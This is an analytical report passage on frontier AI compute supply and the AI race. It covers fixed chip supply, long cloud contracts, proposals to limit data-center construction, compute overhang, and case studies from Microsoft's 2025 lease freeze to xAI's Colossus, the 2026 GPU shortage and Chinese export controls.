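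Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds safety spending to this kind of contest. In their model, a modest discount for one lab can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it less likely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored lab can be more careful. Cheaper compute for everyone increases the danger only if systems become harder to keep safe quickly enough as their performance improves. In theory, then, selling more compute can speed up AI without making it more dangerous.

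### When total supply is fixed

The first formula assumes that labs can buy as much compute as they want at price *c*. Suppose instead that chipmakers can produce only 100 units and four cloud companies buy 25 each. If one company stops buying, the chipmakers can sell its 25 units to the other three, which rent them to the labs. The labs still have 100 units in total, though one lab may lose its place in the queue or pay a different price.

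If the company that withdraws controls power and buildings nobody else can replace, the total falls from 100 to 75. The labs still spend the same amount, so the price rises by a third. Most cases lie between this and full replacement by other suppliers. If the remaining suppliers expand by 1% for every 1% rise in price, losing a quarter of the supply lowers the total by about 13%, so roughly half of the lost capacity was additional.

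A seller adds to the total supply of compute only if it eases the limit holding that supply back. Paying for a new power plant does this when electricity is scarce, but outbidding someone else for an existing grid connection does not. A company that designs its own chips adds little if they need the same memory and factory space as the chips they replace. Over several years, large orders can also lead suppliers to build new factories, so a long cutback by all four hyperscalers would shrink even a supply that looks fixed today.

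Compute is clearly scarce, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of this year's rise in GPU rental prices. The evidence about which input is scarcest is mixed:

- **Chips:** The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered hardware into use in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. If power or buildings had been the main limit, chips would have waited longer.
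- **Memory:** Amazon cited the higher cost of memory when it raised its 2026 budget.
- **Finished sites:** Microsoft can get chips faster than buildings, and outside providers delivered some of its capacity late.

The limit may also differ between companies and change over time. A company without a finished building can't use more chips this winter, but it can put up the building over three years, so the output of chip and memory factories matters more over that period. If memory is the limit, Amazon or Oracle would mostly help their competitors by building less. If the limit is powered sites, their construction adds compute that the labs could not quickly replace.

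### Pressure from long contracts

Long contracts can also put pressure on labs to raise revenue quickly after the data centers open. Anthropic has to make large minimum payments, but Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic owes for the twelve months after September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to pay.

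In the simplest theory, a fixed compute bill doesn't change a lab's plans, because the lab already wanted to earn as much as it could. The bill matters if the lab might be unable to pay it. Suppose a lab expects $80 billion of revenue and owes $70 billion for compute. If a rival's better model takes a fifth of its sales, it has $64 billion and is $6 billion short. A lab that rented by the hour could rent fewer chips. The lab with the long contract stands to lose more by falling behind, so it has a stronger reason to release its next model first, which has the same effect in the contest formula as a larger prize.

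Anthropic could cover a shortfall that large for years from its cash and short-term investments, so its contracts probably put less pressure on it today than their size suggests. A lab with less cash would come under pressure sooner.

A large compute bill can also slow a lab's research by pushing it to move chips to serving customers, which earns money sooner. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move capacity between research and customers. Anthropic also said that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably sell more if it did less research. In Gan's model of the race, halving the share of compute used for research from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to 22. The delay is short because research slows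 by less than half and the lab's total compute keeps growing.

Research has taken a growing share of Anthropic's compute, so its accounts don't show a shift toward customers so far. OpenAI shifted toward serving users in 2025, but its largest payments to Oracle had not yet begun, so growing demand explains the shift better than debt does.

The payment dates probably matter most. A lab that needs money within months can get it by serving more users with its current model. But about half of what Anthropic owes is due after 2030, and the company can hardly expect to cover that half with revenue from today's models. Contracts this long give it a strong reason to keep developing better models.

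### The case for limiting construction

If more compute speeds up the AI race, limiting data-center construction could slow it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one race between companies and another between the United States and China, and he sees only financial and physical constraints on either.

Supporters of a slowdown can point out that a compute shortage affects every lab at once, whereas a lab that slows down alone risks losing customers. Mowshowitz says Anthropic will not slow down by itself. He reads its prospectus as saying that most such measures have to cover the whole industry. In Gan's main scenario, one lab's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would, and rivals don't react at all to a small slowdown. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful. In their model, competitors also slow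 down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, according to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work.

The benefit would be more time for safety research. Under Gan's assumptions, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Both numbers depend on a pessimistic scenario, but in that model slower development reduces the danger whenever safety knowledge accumulates fast enough. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and a coauthor, argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the winner's gains and neglect the alternatives. In a February 2026 Pew survey of Americans, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher.

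But a construction limit is an imprecise way to slow frontier research. Most of the world's AI chips were being used for other work at the end of 2025, and the leading labs can outbid many of the other users. A mild shortage might therefore hurt small developers and ordinary businesses before it took any chips from OpenAI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, whose writers are unsure whether slowing AI is worth the costs, proposes that any rule should interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, a standard that a general limit on data centers would not meet.

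Limiting resources could make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that when only a few firms compete, extra resources can lead them to spend more on safety. For some markets, they recommend limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

### Relocation abroad

One objection to limiting data-center construction is that companies would build in other countries instead. This is the fixed-supply case with countries in place of cloud companies. If the United States limited construction while chipmakers kept producing, the same chips could go to data centers abroad. American labs could rent those data centers too, since the large site a training run needs doesn't have to be in the United States. Companies would still lose the time it takes to build new sites. A limit would be harder to avoid if it also covered chip sales or if several countries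 adopted it together.

The stronger version of the objection is that foreign developers would take the lead. The philosophy teacher's essay summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will" and names the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the case in 2024, as a supporter. The essay disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the winner's AI could destroy the winner, racing may be the worse choice even when the other side continues. So the disagreement is largely about how likely a disaster is.

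Openly released models, including those from China's DeepSeek, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A one-sided pause of a year could therefore let followers catch up. Taking the lead would be harder, because followers progress quickly partly by learning from stronger models, and a pause would leave them with fewer to learn from. Noahpinion says any rule should avoid putting cautious countries at a disadvantage, which is a reason to prefer an international limit to a national one.

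### Better algorithms instead of more chips

Labs short of chips might compensate with better methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute those methods take to develop. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

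A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the improvements, as would a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, reports only experiments run on a single machine with eight older chips. Any realistic limit on data centers would leave labs with thousands of times more compute than this, so it wouldn't stop researchers from having and testing new ideas.

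But the published experiments used only part of the research compute. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, many of the later tests of whether an idea also worked in large models, reinforcement learning, and everything the leading closed labs keep secret. Among the improvements that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI also spent billions of dollars on research compute in 2025, which it probably would not have done if a few machines were enough.

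However, researchers who expect a shortage would look harder for methods that need little compute, an effect that can't be measured from past data. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety, with legal rules alongside the caps.

### Stockpiled chips and ideas

According to the overhang argument, a limit on AI development may lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. If chips and untested ideas accumulate while the limit is in force, labs can use them all afterward. The resulting jump would be harder to manage than steady progress.

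Gan's model of the race contains a version of this effect. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that waits has more chips when it resumes. Finishing the 18-month period takes as much research as the labs' starting compute could do in about 32 months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the same equations give the effect of different limits during the first year:

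| First 12 months | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 months | none |
| Research stops, chips keep accumulating | 23 months | 5 months |
| No new compute, then growth resumes from the lower level | 25 months | 7 months |
| No new compute, then labs install a year's stockpile at once | 20 months | 2 months |

Gan doesn't report the three delays, and they depend on the scenario's assumptions. But they suggest that the overhang argument is stronger against a pause in research than against a real halt in new compute. The labs' chips keep piling up during a research pause. If chip production falls along with construction, there is no stockpile to install afterwards, so a one-year halt delays the finish by more than a one-year research pause does.

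If chipmakers keep producing during the limit and companies store the chips, most of the delay disappears. Storage is expensive because chips lose value as better ones come out, and companies would also need powered buildings ready for them. A stockpile is therefore most likely if everyone expects the limit to be short and builders can prepare the sites in the meantime. The model leaves out a stockpile of untested ideas, which is harder to prevent. Researchers would keep developing methods on the chips they have, and some of those methods would work best in the larger models labs could train once the limit ended.

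## Cases of scarce compute and of sellers holding back

Gan calculates delays from equations, but labs have also run short of compute in practice several times since 2024. In one case, a hyperscaler chose to build less. In others, a lab built its own data centers, prices jumped, a government blocked chip exports, or data centers opened late. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, because the companies had reasons for their choices and other things changed in the same months.

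### Microsoft holds back

Microsoft reacted to ChatGPT sooner than the other hyperscalers. From early 2023 to mid-2024, it signed over 60% of all new leases for finished data centers, according to *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025). They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks construction sites and sells its data to investors. Microsoft then stopped signing leases. It also froze 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects that were due to open in 2025 and 2026, even though they had power and permits.

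Microsoft's pullback reached the press in February 2025, when *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported the findings of the investment bank TD Cowen. A month later the bank estimated that Microsoft had walked away from 2 gigawatts of leases. According to Patel and colleagues, that figure covered only non-binding letters of intent, and Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. The leases it gave up would have added capacity only from 2027, so the frozen 1.5 gigawatts is the better measure of what Microsoft withheld in the first two years. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) puts the total shortfall by 2028 at more than 3.5 gigawatts.

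During the freeze, Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity. Microsoft (2025) announced on January 21, 2025 that it would instead have a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft turned the business down. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's building of extra capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

OpenAI used this freedom quickly. Seven weeks later CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. In May the two companies added up to $4 billion (Ludlow, 2025), and OpenAI completed its deal with Google. In July OpenAI agreed with Oracle on another 4.5 gigawatts and said it had begun early training and inference at Abilene on racks that Oracle had started delivering in June. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on October 28, in the agreement that also included OpenAI's $250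 billion Azure commitment. A few days later OpenAI signed with Amazon and said it would start using Amazon's chips immediately and expected the rest of the capacity by the end of 2026.

### Did OpenAI lose capacity?

OpenAI's total capacity tripled in 2024 and slightly more than tripled in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, according to its chief financial officer in Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar adds that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster, so OpenAI had less than it wanted. But that was also true when Microsoft was building as fast as it could.

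The new suppliers provided only part of the computing capacity OpenAI added in 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that two of the site's buildings, with a combined 206 megawatts, were running at the end of the year. That is about a sixth of what OpenAI added during the year. Much of the rest probably came from Microsoft, which was filling two more buildings for OpenAI in Arizona and had a 300-megawatt one built in Georgia. Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that Microsoft had been increasing OpenAI's training capacity tenfold every 18 months and thought it important to continue. Microsoft did decline to take on more of OpenAI's growth, but that is much milder than cutting a customer off.

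A rough upper limit on OpenAI's loss in 2025 is about three and a half months of growth. This assumes that half of the frozen 1.5 gigawatts would have opened by the end of the year, that OpenAI would have got all of it, and that no other supplier made up for any of it. OpenAI would then have had 2.65 gigawatts instead of 1.9. The real loss was probably far smaller, because the frozen projects were spread around the world, Microsoft wanted some of the space for its own products, and Nvidia could sell the chips meant for those buildings to somebody else.

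OpenAI may even have gained time by moving some of its work to Oracle. Oracle broke ground at Abilene in May 2024 and had the first building running 16 months later. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that the first phase of the Wisconsin site Microsoft was building for OpenAI was still not open more than two years after groundbreaking. They also expected the Wisconsin expansion to get its full power supply a year after Abilene passed a gigawatt. But Oracle had begun work at Abilene eight months before Microsoft loosened its contract with OpenAI in January 2025. A replacement started from nothing at that point would have taken much longer.

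The one visible shortage came on February 27, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Altman said the company did not have enough GPUs to include the cheaper plan. Thousands more would arrive within a week, according to TechSpot (2025). OpenAI had already trained the model, so the shortage delayed its use rather than its development. Microsoft's freeze is unlikely to have caused the shortage, since few of the frozen buildings could have opened by then.

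### Who moved first, and who paid

OpenAI may have begun turning to other suppliers before Microsoft held back. *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*, published by Bisnow, quotes a TD Cowen note that attributed the withdrawal largely to Microsoft's decision "to not support incremental Open AI training workloads". But according to Computer Weekly, the same bank had written in January that OpenAI's leaders complained Microsoft was moving too slowly. If OpenAI was already leaving, Microsoft needed fewer buildings, and its withdrawal was partly a response to lower demand from OpenAI.

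Nadella gave the Dwarkesh Podcast other reasons. Microsoft didn't want to be "a hoster for one company", didn't want to fill gigawatts of space with a single generation of Nvidia chips, and needed data centers in countries whose laws require data to stay there. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* adds that demand for Microsoft's own AI products was weaker than expected. None of these reasons was about slowing AI down, and Microsoft never asked its competitors to build less. A hyperscaler that held back for safety could try to persuade others to join it, so Microsoft's case doesn't test that kind of restraint.

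Google took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up abroad, and Meta took some too, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon also took some. Not all of this capacity went to OpenAI's suppliers. Meta uses its sites for its own products and models, so the pause moved some capacity from one group of developers to another even where the total stayed the same.

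OpenAI's exclusive contract with Microsoft probably threatened its growth more than the paused data-center construction did. Reuters' *OpenAI taps Google in unprecedented cloud deal despite AI rivalry, sources say* (2025) cites a source who said that OpenAI and Google had discussed their deal for months, but that OpenAI's lock-in with Microsoft had kept them from signing it. If Microsoft had stopped expanding and also kept its exclusive right, OpenAI could not have replaced the missing capacity. A seller holding back matters far more when the customer has agreed not to buy elsewhere.

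Microsoft itself eventually ran short of compute. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that the $250 billion agreement with OpenAI takes up about 7 gigawatts, which left Microsoft without enough chips to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud or to run its Copilot assistants. By August 2026 Microsoft had signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts, but most of that capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028.

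This case is good evidence that one hyperscaler can hold back without slowing a leading lab much, at least for a year or so. But OpenAI had the advantage of a partner that kept delivering, a rival supplier already building, and investors willing to pay. The case is weaker evidence about 2026 and after, when most of the capacity Microsoft gave up would have opened and the other suppliers had little to spare.

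### Colossus

xAI comes closest to being a frontier lab that did without the hyperscalers, though it began with one. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, according to Epoch AI. By that September it had 100,000 GPUs of its own running at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and by February 2025 about 200,000.

The first phase of xAI's Colossus took 122 days to build. xAI saved time by converting existing buildings and generating its own electricity from gas turbines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that it later put a power plant a kilometer over the state border to avoid a permitting process. Hyperscalers could do the same, but they usually build data centers meant to last 15 years or more and have a reputation with regulators to protect. xAI also had a very rich founder. The company spent $6 billion on Colossus in 2024, while Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion in total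 on cloud computing that year.

At the end of 2024, xAI had about 203,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, almost the same as Anthropic's 209,000 and a little over half of OpenAI's 384,000. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which matched the score of OpenAI's o3 on the Epoch index about three months after o3 came out. xAI, founded in 2023, had nearly caught up with OpenAI, mainly using a data center it built itself. That weakens the fifth link, because at least one lab could get enough compute without a hyperscaler building the data center.

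Grok 4 gives some reason to doubt that a large data center is enough to lead. xAI trained it with more than five times the compute used for some 2026 Claude models that scored higher. But Anthropic had about twice as much compute as xAI by the end of 2025, so its later lead could come from more chips as well as better methods. The two labs also differ in staff, data and customers, and xAI spent part of this period setting up new hardware.

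In May 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which suggests that the site's chips were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. SpaceXAI kept far more chips than it rented out, so it did not give up on training large models. But if it had expected to overtake Anthropic by using those chips itself, renting them to Anthropic would have been an odd choice, unless the rent was very high.

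SpaceX's independence from the hyperscalers may not last either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from 2 gigawatts a year earlier, at a cost of around $50 billion a gigawatt. They think it can pay for this with financing from Nvidia and by charging very high rents. Google is already a tenant, and they expect Microsoft to become the largest customer. If they are right, the hyperscalers will fund much of SpaceX's buildout, which is the main alternative to their own.

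### The shortage of 2026

GPU rental prices fell for two years and then rose. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. GPU prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI.

That average hides what labs pay for a large block of chips they can use almost at once. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be Nvidia's Blackwell chips and counts as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The price per H100-equivalent is:

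$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.50 an hour

In August 2025, three-year contracts cost only $1.30 to $1.60 for the same amount of computing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or up to $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That works out to about $6 an hour if the Colossus 2 part is small. Some of the difference is the normal price of flexibility, since the two tenants can leave on 90 days' notice. But a short contract usually adds far less than a tripling, and the higher price shows how much avoiding a few months' wait was worth to these companies.

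The labs can afford such prices because they earn so much from users. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues simulated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models running on recent Nvidia hardware and estimated revenue of over $100 billion a year for each gigawatt, against about $12 billion in rent at ordinary prices. The revenue estimate assumes that the lab sells everything the hardware can produce at list prices, so real revenue must be lower. Half the estimated revenue would still cover the rent at SpaceX's highest rate of $50 billion.

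Supply grew in 2026, but demand grew even faster, which caused the shortage. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s and double the previous quarter's shipments. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Because supply was still growing, the shortage can't directly show what would happen if hyperscalers built less, but it does show how labs behave when they can't get all the compute they want.

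### What the labs gave up

The shortage clearly affected service to users, as at Microsoft, and the labs' costs. Anthropic's short-term compute was expensive enough to lower its margin.

Signs of slower research are much harder to find. Anthropic put a larger share of its compute into research in early 2026 than in 2025, and METR found that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. During the shortage, Anthropic's Fable 5 set a record on the Epoch index, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both labs protected research when chips were scarce, or at least did not cut it enough to interrupt their releases.

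Progress might still have been faster with cheaper chips. A lab with a fixed budget gets 23% less compute if every chip costs 30% more. Under the proportional rule in the model by Whitfill and his coauthors, this would delay a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year by a little over two months. That estimate is probably too high for the average lab, because OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their chips under long contracts signed at older prices, and both labs' budgets grew during the year. Anthropic's researchers named compute as one of the two things still limiting them, which fits a modest loss that outsiders would not notice.

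OpenAI had expected the shortage to hurt Anthropic more than this. In a memo titled "Compute is the ballgame", it told investors that scale was "now a real differentiator" and compared its own capacity with Anthropic's. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. It did, mostly financially. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added one with CoreWeave, and in May it took Colossus 1.

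Like Google's rentals to Anthropic, the Colossus lease moved chips from one frontier lab to another without adding to the world's total. But within months, and without a hyperscaler, it gave Anthropic a quarter more compute than it had in December. A lab with Anthropic's revenue can evidently overcome a shortage by renting chips, though this would be harder if no large owner were willing to rent them out.

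### Chinese labs under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The resulting shortage is the longest of the five cases and the only one a government imposed on purpose.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite scarce compute. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months on average from January to May 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which covers only cybersecurity, put the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

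The newer figure measures a narrower set of skills, so it does not prove that the gap grew. A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. In early 2026, the average gap was 8 points on the Epoch index, which closed models would need about seven months to gain at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The lag was only four months, so they must have been improving unusually fast.

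Z.ai was six or seven months behind Anthropic in cybersecurity, a much shorter lag than the difference in compute would suggest. Anthropic spent about 19 times as much on research compute in 2025 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. Anthropic's spending was rising quickly, so the ratio over the same months was probably closer to 12. If research compute alone determined when a lab reached each milestone, and compute grew fourfold a year, a lab with a twelfth as much would be about 21 months behind.

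Several things could explain the difference:

- **Skill:** Developers short of chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one, and Z.ai may simply be efficient.
- **Copying:** Like other followers, Chinese developers can use methods that leading labs have published or revealed, and can train on American models' answers.
- **Benchmarks:** Open-weight models may do better on tests than in use, if their developers prepare for the tests more.

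Smuggled or rented chips distort any comparison based on what the export rules allow, but they matter less here because Z.ai's spending should include the chips it rents, wherever they are. Renting can be substantial. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips from all the large American cloud companies and trains its video models in Arizona. Where this happens, export controls affect who owns the chips more than who uses them, and American hyperscalers are speeding up a Chinese developer.

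Export controls cannot explain the whole gap in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai are young companies with a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue, and they could not have afforded its compute bill even if chip exports had been unrestricted. ByteDance has far more money, so its use of American data centers is stronger evidence that chips are hard to get in China, though it may also have found them cheaper or easier to run abroad.

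The Chinese labs show that a developer can stay within about half a year of the leaders with far less compute. But if OpenAI and Anthropic had also had only a twelfth of the compute they actually had, Z.ai would have had less to learn from. The frontier could then have been much less advanced, even with Z.ai trailing it by the same amount of time.

### Late data centers

Delays are useful evidence because labs do not choose them. In early 2025, overheating kept many data centers from using their new GB200 racks, then Nvidia's latest system, for months after delivery. Epoch AI notes that an unusually small share of the chips sold was in operation in the first half of that year. The fault affected many cloud companies at once, so labs could not easily switch to another supplier.

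Labs kept releasing models during the delay. OpenAI released o3 in April, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. The labs could still use their older chips for reinforcement learning, the source of their biggest gains in those months. The delay may have set back their pretraining somewhat. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall rapidly soon after the first two Abilene buildings, with their new Nvidia chips, were fully running. If those chips helped cause the fall, it might have come sooner had the racks been working a few months earlier.

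Abilene itself finished late. In the summer of 2025, ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract* gave mid-2026 as the expected date. By Epoch AI's estimates, only half of the site was running then:

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | 127,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | 255,000 |
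| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | 509,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | 764,000 |
| about November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 |

The last date is projected from the pace of the earlier buildings. It may be a little early, because Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" on November 20.

OpenAI nevertheless trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene before the whole site was ready. Two buildings would have been enough to finish a run as large as Grok 4's within ten weeks. The lack of the other half of the campus affected experiments and service to users more than training. If OpenAI's fleet had grown to around 3.5 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, the 510,000 it was waiting for would have added about 15%. Under the proportional rule, a lab without that extra compute falls about five weeks behind, then catches up as the buildings open.

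The delay in outside capacity that Microsoft disclosed in October 2026 was even smaller. Fitzgerald reports that it cut the company's spending forecast by $5 billion. At Abilene's cost of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, $5 billion buys roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents, a little more than one of Abilene's eight buildings. Even if Microsoft had meant all of that capacity for OpenAI, it would have been less than a tenth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and a much smaller share of its fleet by October. Microsoft also had a strong reason to keep new capacity for its own customers, because it earns far more per chip by selling OpenAI's models than by renting the chips to OpenAI. A delay of this size would be almost impossible to detect in the release date of any lab's next model.
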